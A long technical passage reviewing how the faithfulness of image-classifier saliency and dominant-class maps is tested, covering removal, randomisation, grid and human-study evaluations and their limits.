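A planted square tests the map in only one corner of a picture. The rest of the map needs testing too, because a map can look sensible and still be wrong about what the network used. Researchers call a map faithful if it matches what the network used. They test faithfulness by removing the regions that a map marks, by scrambling the network, or by building images whose correct map they know in advance. Most of these tests score one class map at a time. A dominant-class map also depends on the comparison between classes, so it can show the wrong class for a region even when the separate class maps score well.

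### Removing the marked regions

If a map correctly marks the evidence for a class, erasing that evidence should make the network much less accurate, and erasing everything else should reduce accuracy less. Kumar and colleagues tested this on their digit networks. For each test image, they marked the regions that had activated the filter of the true class, then erased either those regions or the rest of the image. They filled the erased areas with the background colour for MNIST and with a grey patch for the house numbers.

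| What the network saw | MNIST accuracy | House-number accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full image | 99.26% | 92.60% |
| Only the marked regions | 79.89% | 69.12% |
| Everything except the marked regions | 43.45% | 54.46% |

As expected, removing the marked regions lowered performance more than removing everything else. The drops were 56 versus 19 percentage points on MNIST and 38 versus 23 on the house numbers. But the experiment tests only the class map of the true class. It never uses the argmax, so the table would be the same even if CLEAR had given every region the wrong colour.

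Even without the marked regions, the networks were right about half of the time. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since a 3, for example, has similar curves at the top and bottom, and either may be enough to identify it. They describe the accuracy without the marked regions as about half of the accuracy with only those regions. This is true for MNIST, where the ratio is 54%, but the ratio for the house numbers is 79%. Redundancy could explain the accuracy without the marked regions, but so could a map that missed much of the evidence, and the results in the table aren't enough to tell which.

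A map fails a removal test if erasing the regions it marks hurts the classifier no more than erasing other regions of the same size. Kumar and colleagues don't report this comparison or how much of each image they erased. If the marked regions covered most of a digit's strokes, erasing almost any equally large set of stroke pixels would have hurt the classifier.

The control has to match the shape of the regions as well as their size. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) erased parts of bird photographs at random and trained new networks on the damaged pictures. With 50% of each picture missing, accuracy was 71.0% if the missing pixels were scattered and 28.2% if they formed a single rectangle. Neither pattern used any information about a network. CLEAR's regions tend to be compact, so a comparison with scattered pixels would be biased in their favor. A fairer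 control would move each image's own mask to another part of the digit.

The mask also depends on the correct answer. If the network classifies a sloppy 3 as an 8, the map for the true class keeps the strokes that support 3 and drops some of those on the left, which may turn the picture into a clear 3. This effect could account for part of the 79.89%. Using the predicted class to choose the regions would avoid it. Erasing strokes can also create evidence, since an 8 without its left side looks like a 3.

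#### Retraining on the damaged pictures

Erasing pixels can make a network's accuracy collapse even if those pixels were unimportant, because networks often fail on pictures unlike those they trained on. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour, and a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on pictures with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

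Their answer is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Draw a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the changed training images, and measure its accuracy on the changed test images.
4. Repeat the training five times, and compare the result with that for randomly chosen pixels.

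A method fails if removing the pixels it ranks highest lowers accuracy no faster than removing random pixels. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all failed on ImageNet and on collections of food and bird photographs, doing no better than an edge-detection filter. Two methods that combine 15 maps of noisy copies of an image did much better. One squares the scores before averaging them, and the other takes their variance.

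Hooker and colleagues used artificial data to show what retraining adds. The data had 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until those 12 were gone and the informative features began to be removed.

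ROAR's drawback is that it tests a different network from the one the maps explain. For the classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag, a faithful map marks the tag, and ROAR erases it from all the pictures. The new network can learn to recognise horses by their shape instead, so accuracy may hardly fall, giving the faithful map a poor score. ROAR measures whether the marked pixels contain information that is hard to replace, not whether the original network relied on them.

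Retraining also makes it a bigger problem that the shape of the erased region can reveal the class. If a map marks exactly the strokes of a 3, erasing them leaves a hole shaped like a 3, and a new network can learn to recognise the digit from the hole's shape. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) analysed this leak in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills each erased pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the outline of the hole harder to detect. The filled pictures also look less strange than pictures with grey holes, so ROAD can test the original network without retraining it.

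Neither procedure removes the advantage of smooth masks. Song and colleagues took finished maps and either blurred them or replaced each score with the highest one in its 3-by-3 neighbourhood. These steps use neither the image nor the network, so they can't add information about what the network did. They still improved the score in most comparisons:

| | Blurring | Highest neighbouring score |
|---|---|---|
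| ROAR | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 |
| ROAD | 78 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

A two-pixel image shows how a map can score better on a removal test when it doesn't depend on the network. Each pixel is randomly 0 or 1, and the label is the value of the first pixel. If one network's map ranks the first pixel highest and another's ranks the second highest, removing the top-ranked pixel erases the label information only in the first case. If both networks are instead given the same fixed map, which always ranks the first pixel highest, removing that pixel erases the label information in both cases.

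This casts some doubt on the lead of the two methods that succeeded in the ROAR experiment. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels, so part of the lead may come from the shape of the masks. Comparing CLEAR's pixel-level projection with a coarse first stage such as CAM would have the same problem.

#### A removal test for the colours

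One could test the colours of a dominant-class map by covering the image regions marked with one class's colour and recording the change in every logit. In a network that averages local scores, that class's logit should fall the most, because the class has the highest score at every covered location. The earlier example with four locations and three classes shows the expected result, assuming that a covered location scores zero for every class.

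| | Fall in A's logit | Fall in B's logit | Fall in C's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover locations 1 to 3, coloured A | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Cover location 4, coloured B | 0 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

If covering A's region lowered B's logit the most, either the region's colour would be wrong or the covering itself would have affected the classes unequally. Accuracy alone can't show this, because it measures only whether the true class still ranks first.

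### Scrambling the network

A map that looks the same whatever the network has learned can't explain what it learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One replaces trained weights with random numbers, either in a single layer or in every layer from the output down to a chosen depth. The other trains a network on shuffled labels, so it can only memorise its training images, and then draws maps for new images. A method fails if its maps resemble those of the properly trained network.

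Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, which is unsurprising given that its maps, like DeconvNet's, barely depend on the class. Gradient times input has a different weakness, since its maps would still look like the image even if the gradients were random numbers.

#### Competition for pixels

Gupta and Arora designed their competition between classes to pass these tests. It keeps a pixel in the chosen class's map only if that class's score there is positive and the highest of all classes, or negative and the lowest.

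They tried it on VGG-19 with a picture of a bird. Ordinary gradient times input showed the bird whichever layer they randomised. With competition, the map went almost blank when they randomised any one layer, including the last. Adding competition to LRP on VGG-16 removed much, but not all, of the bird's outline. They also trained an AlexNet on MNIST digits with shuffled labels until it predicted those labels with over 98% accuracy. A 3 remained visible in the ordinary map but disappeared from the competitive one.

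Most of this follows from the rule's arithmetic. With $k$ classes and random weights, each class is equally likely to have the highest score at a pixel, so Gupta and Arora expect the chosen class to keep the pixel with probability $1/k$. The rule also keeps pixels where the chosen class has the lowest score, so the probability is closer to $2/k$. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the rule would keep about 100 of the 50,176 pixels in a standard picture. With ten digit classes, it would keep a fifth of the pixels, and the map would look patchy rather than blank.

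Any set of unrelated scores, including pure noise, would produce the same blank map. Gupta and Arora explain why a trained network's map does not go blank, starting from completeness, which ties the sum of a class's scores to its logit. They found that the predicted class's logit is often two to four times as high as the others. Its gradient is therefore more strongly correlated with the image, at about 0.1 to 0.2, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated vectors of 10,000 numbers. As a result, the predicted class wins more pixels than it would by chance.

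But a map can behave correctly in both cases and still be wrong about location. For example, an edge detector marks the outlines in a picture without using the network. We can scale its output to add up to one, then multiply it by each class's logit to get that class's map. These class maps are complete. In the trained network, the predicted class has the highest logit, so it is dominant at every edge and the map shows a crisp outline of the bird. With random weights, the same class has the highest or lowest logit in only about 2 in 1,000 cases. Otherwise it isn't dominant at any pixel, and the map is blank. The method therefore passes the test, even though its maps do not depend on which edges the network used.

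A dominant-class map can't go blank this way, because the argmax always returns a class. With random weights, its colours should vary randomly from pixel to pixel, but its brightness may show the picture more clearly than before. Suppose each class's score at a pixel is the pixel's value times a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a single class, that number varies widely and is often close to zero, but the largest of 1,000 such numbers averages about 3.2 and is usually close to that. Brightness would then be roughly 3.2 times the pixel's value everywhere, which is a good copy of the image.

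Colour and brightness therefore need separate tests. The colours pass if few pixels keep their class after randomisation, while the brightness passes only if the pattern of light and dark changes too. Kumar and colleagues report neither test for CLEAR.

#### Objections to the test

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) examines how much a map should change when the network's weights change. It shows that uninformative maps can score very well, because unrelated noise looks different every time. It also shows that randomising a network from the top down leaves much of its behaviour in place. Feature maps with large values below the randomised layers are still likely to contribute strongly to the output.

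When Gupta and Arora randomised only the last layer in the bird experiment, the layers below still responded to the bird as before. If those responses were strong, they also drove the new, meaningless logits. A faithful map of the scrambled network might then show the bird, so the map that failed the test could be more accurate than the blank map from the competition, which passed.

The test with shuffled labels has a similar difficulty on MNIST. The background is the same in every picture, so even a network that has memorised digits can only use the strokes to tell them apart. A map that shows a 3 therefore isn't necessarily wrong.

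Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two fixes in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One averages maps over several noisy copies of the image, so that random speckle affects the comparison less. The other randomises the whole network and checks whether the map becomes more complex, instead of comparing maps layer by layer. A map that goes blank becomes simpler, so competition for pixels could pass the original test and fail this one.

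Failing the original test is still informative when a method gives nearly the same map for a trained network and a fully random one, but passing it is much weaker evidence. Gupta and Arora themselves considered the tests disruptive and called for subtler ones.

### Grids with known answers

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, tested maps on composite images. They took ImageNet pictures that a network had classified with at least 99% confidence and arranged four of them, each from a different class, in a 2-by-2 grid. The map for each class should put its evidence in the cell that contains that class. If $c_i$ is the class in cell $i$ and $R^+$ is the evidence score with negative values set to zero, the grid score is

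$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{x \in \text{cell } i} R^+(x \mid c_i)}{\sum_{x} R^+(x \mid c_i)}$$

A perfect map scores 1, and one that spreads its evidence evenly scores 0.25. A method fails if it scores near or below 0.25.

The network may actually use evidence from the wrong cell. If two cells show different breeds of dog, the fur in one can raise the logit for the breed in the other. A faithful map would then show evidence in both cells and score lower as a result.

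Rao and colleagues removed this ambiguity by changing the network. They passed each cell through the convolutional layers separately and gave each its own final classifier. A class's logit could then depend only on its own cell, so any evidence a map shows in another cell is certainly wrong. They also put the same class in the top left and bottom right cells. A method that marks everything that looks like the class will mark both, although only one can affect the logit.

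#### Results by method and layer

The researchers drew 2,000 maps per method and setting, first on VGG-11 and ResNet-18. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) extended the work to seven convolutional networks and added LRP. Both studies compare methods at the same layers, which makes the comparison fairer because stopping at the last feature maps, as Grad-CAM normally does, is easier than tracing scores back to the pixels.

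| Method | Ordinary grid, traced to the pixels | Ordinary grid, last feature maps | Disconnected network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Close to chance | High, similar to Grad-CAM | Nearly perfect at every layer |
| Grad-CAM | Poor, with a median below chance on VGG-11 | High | Marks both copies of a repeated class |
| Occlusion | Good for about half of the grids | Higher, similar to Grad-CAM | Nearly perfect at the pixels, slightly lower in later layers |
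| RISE (random masks) | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| LRP, with the $z^+$ rule in most convolutional layers | High | High | Nearly perfect |

Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage comes from stopping at the last feature maps. Gradient times input does about as well there, and it doesn't make Grad-CAM's mistake in the disconnected network. Grad-CAM makes that mistake because it averages the gradients over each feature map, so a feature map that responds to two identical dogs highlights both, even if the gradient at one is zero. With two exact copies, Grad-CAM would assign half of the evidence to a cell that can't affect the logit.

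LRP scored high here, even though the $z^+$ rule had earlier been found to give almost the same map for every class. LRP used that rule only in the convolutional layers. In the fully connected layers it used the epsilon rule, which counts negative contributions, so class differences from the top of the network can survive down to the pixels. The result depends heavily on such settings. LRP did poorly at the pixels when positive contributions got little extra weight. Rao and colleagues also show that the $z^+$ rule can give high scores to pixels with no influence if the network is rewritten in an equivalent form.

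Blurring helped the gradient methods considerably. On VGG-11, integrated gradients traced to the pixels and blurred over a 257-pixel-wide window scored higher than Grad-CAM at the last feature maps. With a 129-pixel window, the two methods also tended to succeed and fail on the same grids (rank correlation 0.80, up from 0.34 before blurring). Blurring adds up nearby scores, which lets positive and negative noise cancel. Because the correct cell is known in this test, a bias towards smooth masks cannot fully explain the gain.

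Blurring improved gradient times input on VGG-11 but not on ResNet-18. Rao and colleagues suspected that the cause was batch normalisation, which shifts values around zero and so changes the sign of many contributions. When they added it to VGG-11, blurring no longer helped there either. For a dominant-class map, any blurring has to be applied to the class scores before the argmax, because labels such as "cat" and "dog" can't be sensibly averaged.

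#### Why grids suit dominant-class maps

Each cell in a grid has a correct colour, so the grid can test the argmax directly. One can draw the dominant-class map for the four classes and measure the share of pixels with the right colour, instead of scoring each class map separately. Colouring the whole picture as one class would score 25%.

The ordinary grid score can't replace this count, because it ignores differences in scale between classes. Here is a made-up example with two cells:

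| | Score in P's cell | Score in Q's cell | Grid score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class P | 3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Class Q | 2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Class Q, all scores doubled | 4 | 6 | 0.6 |

With the original scores, both cells get the right colour. After the doubling, both get Q's colour, but Q's grid score is still 0.6. Counting colours would reveal the problem. Removal and randomisation tests can't check this as directly because neither provides a correct class for each location.

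The ordinary grid is a stricter test of colours than the disconnected network. In the disconnected network, no class can receive evidence from outside its own cell, so even a tiny positive score makes a class dominant in its cell. The disconnected network is better at detecting methods that place evidence where none can exist.

Grids show only whether the map places evidence in the right cell, not whether it places it on the right part of the object, so Rao and colleagues call a good score in the disconnected network necessary but not sufficient. Their pictures are also unusually easy, because the network was almost certain about each one. Finally, grids keep the competing classes in separate cells. A grid with a Chihuahua in one cell and a Shih-Tzu in another doesn't test whether the map correctly shows which breed a single face supports, which is where readers are most likely to need the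 colours.

Standard grids also let researchers see typical results instead of chosen examples. Rao and colleagues sort all the maps for one cell by grid score, divide them into groups from best to worst, and average the maps in each group. The best and worst 2% form separate groups.

### Results for transformers

Rao and colleagues left transformers to later work. In *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on four transformers. A transformer layer acts on its input like a matrix that depends on that input. The gradient therefore combines the matrix's effect on the image with how the matrix would change if the image changed. The DAVE method keeps only the matrix's effect on the image, averages it over 50 slightly rotated and noisy copies, and multiplies the result by the pixel values.

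| Grid score (%) | ViT-B | DeiT-B | DeiT-III-B | DINO ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 32.67 | 30.25 | 30.01 | 33.28 |
| Integrated gradients | 39.86 | 36.11 | 31.68 | 36.98 |
| LeGrad (gradients of attention) | 47.71 | 42.58 | 34.62 | 28.96 |
| AttnLRP (LRP adapted to attention) | 58.40 | 54.63 | 53.84 | 37.49 |
| DAVE | 60.19 | 63.52 | 65.76 | 51.33 |

Wróbel and colleagues describe their grid score as a check on whether the highest-scoring location falls in the right region, rather than as a share of the evidence, so their percentages shouldn't be compared with those of Rao and colleagues. In their table, methods made for transformers mostly score higher than general ones, but the scores also depend on the network. AttnLRP scores 21 points lower on DINO, which learned its features without labels, than on ViT-B, and LeGrad drops from third place to last.

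Changing the network can help more than changing the method. B-cos transformers have layers designed so that the network's own calculation also serves as an explanation. Their built-in maps scored 79.67% and 87.66% in two versions, and DAVE raised these scores to 84.00% and 88.43%.

Two classifiers that always make the same predictions can get very different grid scores. Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, added the same set of numbers to the last-layer weights of every class. This arbitrary shift, discussed earlier, leaves all the probabilities unchanged, yet LRP's grid score was 65.7% for one version and 11.9% for the other.

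The colours of a dominant-class map should be less affected. For methods that are linear in the last-layer weights, such a shift doesn't change the argmax, so a test that counts correct colours would give both versions the same score. Gairola and colleagues also improved the individual class maps. They kept the rest of the network fixed and, like Oh and Noh, trained the last layer to make a separate yes-or-no decision for each class. The resulting maps put more of their evidence on the right objects, in both transformers and convolutional networks.

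Coarse maps can gain an unfair advantage in tests based on the single highest score. *Playing the network backward* (2026) examines a common version that counts a success if any pixel tied for the highest score lies on the object. In a map made of superpixels or transformer patches, hundreds or thousands of pixels can tie. Picking one of the tied pixels at random removed most of the advantage of two superpixel methods, LIME and KernelSHAP. Averaging every map over the same 16-by-16-pixel squares brought the leading methods' results closer together. Two forms of LRP led on the transformer ViT-B/16, while Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and one form of LRP led on ResNet-50.

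*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) makes a broader comparison of 13 methods on eight networks, using the same 1,000 images for every combination. It draws each heatmap for the predicted class only. Testing dominant-class maps on the same images would also require maps for the rival classes, with all scores on a common scale.

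## What a map of regions and classes cannot explain

A dominant-class map that passes all these tests shows the right class for each region, but not what the network detected there or how it would respond if the image changed.

### A region is not a feature

A map can correctly link a bird's head to the class "northern flicker", a kind of woodpecker, without showing whether the network responded to the colour of the red stripe there, its shape or both.

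Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, use this bird to demonstrate a method that divides a class map by feature as well as by location. Their method, CRP, builds on LRP. At a chosen layer, CRP lets relevance continue only through a selected set of feature maps, $\theta$:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hj}}\;\mathbf{1}[j\in\theta]\;R_j$$

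This is LRP's rule with one new term, $\mathbf{1}[j\in\theta]$, which is 1 if unit $j$ belongs to a selected feature map and 0 otherwise. Applying the rule to each feature map in turn gives a set of pixel maps that add up to the ordinary class map, so the total of each pixel map shows how much its feature map contributed.

To find out what a feature map responds to, Achtibat and colleagues collect the images in which it contributed most to a class and crop them to the relevant part. The crops were all red for one feature map and showed dark eyes for another. An ordinary heatmap of a flicker, a kind of woodpecker, highlighted the head, but their method, Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), identified the dotted texture of the plumage as the most relevant feature.

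They also draw a "concept atlas", which is similar to the dominant-class map. It divides the picture into superpixels and labels each with the feature map that contributed most there. It also shows the second-largest contributor, which revealed that the network had also used a red stripe in the bird's tail.

CRP is especially informative when two classes compete for the same region. Achtibat and colleagues found four feature maps in a VGG-16 that all responded to keys and buttons. In a picture of a remote control, the two that represented round buttons supported "remote control", while one that represented keyboard keys counted against it. In a picture of a laptop, this pattern was almost reversed. A dominant-class map could colour the buttons "remote control", but it wouldn't show that their roundness supported that class.

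However, CRP doesn't name the features, so a person has to guess what the crops have in common. One feature map can also respond to several things. The VGG-16 feature map that responded to the thin white lettering of watermarks also responded to a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web.

### Evidence from several regions together

A map gives each region its own score, but a class may depend on a combination of regions. Suppose a class scores 1 if two patches are both visible and 0 otherwise. Covering either patch lowers the score from 1 to 0, so each has an effect of 1. These effects add up to 2, although covering both patches lowers the score by only 1.

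A complete method has to divide that point between the patches, and completeness alone doesn't determine how. If we start with both patches covered and uncover patch 1 first, nothing happens until we uncover patch 2, so patch 2 gets the whole point. In the opposite order, patch 1 gets it. Shapley values, the rule from game theory behind SHAP, average over all orders and give each patch half a point.

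Now suppose either patch is enough on its own. Covering only one has no effect, so the separate effects add up to 0. Shapley values again give each patch half a point.

| | Both patches needed | Either patch enough |
|---|---|---|
| Score with both visible | 1 | 1 |
| Score with one visible | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of covering one patch | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each patch | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Joint effect | 1 | −1 |

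The two Shapley maps are identical, but covering one patch removes all the evidence in the first case and none in the second. The joint effect in the last row distinguishes the two cases. It is the score with both patches visible, minus the score with only patch 1, minus the score with only patch 2, plus the score with neither. It is easy to compute for one pair of regions, but a grid of 14 by 14 cells has 19,110 pairs, and a class may need three or more regions together.

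The way a method divides joint evidence between patches can also change the map's colours. If a rival class scores 0.7 at patch 1, the rival is dominant there when the method splits one point of joint evidence equally, but the original class is dominant when patch 1 gets the whole point.

Some networks limit interactions between regions by design. If the logit is an average of local scores, two regions can interact only when they lie inside the same cell's window. In the MNIST network, strokes more than 14 pixels apart therefore contribute separately to the logit. BagNets apply the same design to photographs. In a network whose windows cover the whole image, any two regions can interact.

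A VGG-16's heatmap for a photograph of a safe highlighted a watermark across the middle. Achtibat and colleagues switched off the 20 feature maps most relevant to the watermark, one after another, and found that those feature maps had helped the network but had not decided the answer. A dominant-class map that coloured the watermark as "safe" would be correct, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the network needed the watermark.

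When several regions are each sufficient, one map can't show which combinations would be enough. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) mentions an alternative that joins several heatmaps into a graph of the different minimal changes that would alter the output.

### Predicting the effect of a change

People often use a map to predict how a classifier would respond if the picture were different, such as whether it would still recognise a horse without the copyright tag. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a large family of methods can't reliably support such predictions.

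The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Completeness is defined relative to a baseline, such as a black image. Linearity means that when the output is a sum of functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

The theorem also rests on two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the reader is asking about.
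- The class of possible networks is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question inside that range with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size generally meet this condition.

Imagine a reader who uses the scores to decide between two possibilities, such as whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the output. Let $p_1$ be the reader's worst-case chance of being right among networks in which the output rises, and $p_2$ the same for networks in which it falls. However the reader uses the scores,

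$$p_1 + p_2 \le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, so the scores guarantee nothing better than guessing.

A pixel's score does not show how the output would respond to a small change in that pixel. Suppose two networks each take a single pixel as input. If the pixel's value is 1 and the baseline is 0, a complete method must give the pixel a score of $f(1) - f(0)$. Network A's output always equals the pixel's value. Network B's output rises from 0 to 1.2 as the pixel goes from 0 to 0.8, then falls steadily, reaching 1 when the pixel reaches 1. The pixel scores 1 in both networks, but brightening it slightly raises A's output and lowers B's.

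Drawing maps for more classes doesn't solve this, because the theorem still holds when the reader sees the scores for every class. A dominant-class map shows only some of those scores, so it has the same limitation.

The result concerns guarantees across a whole class of networks. It doesn't show that a map will mislead on any particular trained network, and it doesn't cover local methods such as plain gradients or LIME. For a small enough change, the gradient shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. Restricting the class of networks can also help. In the bias-free networks described earlier, gradient times input is complete, and its score for a positive pixel has the same sign as the gradient, so the score correctly predicts whether the output rises or falls when that pixel is increased very slightly.

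Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, which might behave better than the worst case. They trained ten networks on each of three image collections: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). They varied individual pixels by up to 10% of their range and compared the results with predictions based on the maps. SHAP, integrated gradients, gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image) all did about as well as guessing. On tables of data, such as credit applications, the last three sometimes did much better.

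The experiment uses single pixels, so it is a harsh test of a map that people read by region. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiment doesn't show how well maps predict the effect of covering a whole region.

The alternative that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to change the image and run the network again. Suppose that the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in a feature, and that we vary the feature by up to $\delta$. If the output changes by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in that range, $n$ random trials detect the sensitivity with probability

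$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five trials give a 92% chance. Searching all combinations of changes to ten pixels takes about 20,000 trials for a chance above 90%. But testing one specific edit, such as painting over a tag, takes only one more run of the network, and a map can suggest which edit to try.

### Different maps for the same prediction

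Tiny changes to an image can move the evidence on a map without changing the prediction. Suppose the two largest values in a max-pooling block are 1.01 and 1.00. The output is 1.01, and gradient times input assigns all the evidence to the first position. If a faint change swaps the two values, the output is still 1.01, but all the evidence moves to the second position. If a rival class scores 0.5 at both positions, the two positions also swap colours on the map.

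CLEAR's unpooling has the same weakness, because it relies on the same positions. In the MNIST network, the evidence would move by only a pixel or so, but in the last pooling layer of a standard VGG-16, neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart.

Changing the network can have a similar effect. In the one-pixel example, lowering network A's output for a black image from 0 to −3 raises the pixel's score from 1 to 4, even if the network behaves the same near the actual image. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, any two different scores can come from networks that behave identically near the input. Someone could exploit this to hide a shortcut, and it doesn't always take much. Lerma and Lucas moved Grad-CAM's evidence to an empty corner without changing any prediction.

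Averaging maps over slightly noisy copies of the image helps with the first problem. In the pooling example, it would give each position about half of the evidence. It offers little protection against a deliberately altered network. Covering the suspected shortcut and checking the output is safer, because that tests the prediction itself.

### What people learn from heatmaps

An incomplete explanation can still be useful. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) measured usefulness by how well people learned to predict a network's answers. In each of three rounds, their 1,150 participants studied five images with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Some participants also saw a heatmap with each image they studied, but nobody saw heatmaps while predicting.

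The table shows accuracy in the last round for three pairs of classes. The network for huskies and wolves relied on the background, such as snow or grass. The leaves came from two plant families that non-experts find hard to tell apart, and the foxes were kit foxes and red foxes.

| Heatmap during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Plain gradient | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
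| Integrated gradients | 73.2% | 85.3% | 58.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

Across all three rounds, several methods helped significantly with the huskies and the leaves, but none helped with the foxes. Better scores on a deletion test didn't predict which maps would be useful. Colin and colleagues found that the visual similarity between the two classes' highlighted regions was a better predictor. A viewer can easily see what is special about snow when a heatmap highlights it, but still doesn't know what to look for when the heatmap highlights the same part of two similar foxes. There were only three tasks, so other differences between them could also explain the pattern.

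Class colours would probably not have helped with the foxes, because the participants already knew the network's prediction for each training image. They did not know which feature led to it.

#### Comparing several class maps

Most of these studies show people one class map at a time. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) showed participants four class maps of the same image side by side, without class names, and asked them which class was correct and which the network had predicted. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. HIVE consisted of 19 studies with 50 people each. The table gives the results for bird photographs.

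| Question | Network's prediction | Grad-CAM | BagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which class is correct? | Right | 71.2% | 45.6% |
| Which class is correct? | Wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% |
| Which class did the network predict? | Right | 69.2% | 50.4% |
| Which class did the network predict? | Wrong | 53.6% | 30.0% |

The low scores in the second row don't necessarily mean the maps are wrong. When a network predicts the wrong class, a faithful map should show that class as dominant too. Checking the map against the network's prediction is therefore a fairer test.

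Participants shown BagNet's maps for four classes did surprisingly poorly at identifying which class it had predicted. BagNet always predicts the class whose map has the highest total, so they only had to pick the map with the most red and the least blue, but the four maps looked too similar. A dominant-class map would make the differences at each location easier to see, but not the totals.

In another task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. For bird images, they judged 67.2% of the wrong predictions correct with Grad-CAM and 57.6% with BagNet. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but they had no comparison group without explanations, so it is unclear how much the maps contributed.

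CWOX's matching study also showed several class maps, but only two at a time. Neither study tested a single picture coloured by dominant class.

#### Finding a shortcut nobody has mentioned

The shortcut cases described earlier suggest that maps can reveal problems nobody expected. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some classifiers relied on a planted shortcut, and only one group of participants knew this was possible.

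For classifiers with a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps, whether or not participants had received the warning. The heatmaps made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifier. The only group with a median of 2 had received the warning and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a concept chosen by the user affects a class.

Adebayo and colleagues also found that a map can mark a feature the network ignores. They added a tag to dog pictures and measured how closely each map matched one that marked only the tag, with 1 for a perfect match. Integrated gradients scored 0.79 for a network that relied on the tag and 0.77 for one that ignored it. Plain gradients scored higher for the network that ignored the tag, at 0.76, than for the one that relied on it, at 0.71.

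*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the broader conclusion and argues that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues accept that heatmaps can confirm a visible shortcut that someone already suspects, given an image that contains the shortcut and a map for the class associated with it. A dominant-class map could remove the need to guess the class, but it would still require an image that contains the shortcut. The methods also struggled to reveal reliance on a blurred background, even when the researchers knew about that reliance.

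Adding information about features can help people check whether a network relies on a known shortcut. Achtibat and colleagues trained one network to rely on a thick black border and another to ignore it. They told participants about the border and asked whether it had affected each prediction. Each method had 25 participants, and guessing would give the right answer half the time.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it didn't |
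|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |

People who used integrated gradients did worst but reported the highest confidence, about 77%. CRP received the lowest ratings for clarity, perhaps because it gave people more to take in. So asking people whether an explanation is clear or convincing is a poor substitute for testing what they can do with it.

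Several studies from 2026 measure how people judge heatmaps rather than how well they understand the network. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether heatmaps gave enough information and whether they trusted the classification. In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), people marked the parts of a painting they considered relevant to a class, then ranked seven heatmaps by how well they matched those parts. This ranking measures agreement with human expectations, but the network may rely on other parts of the painting.

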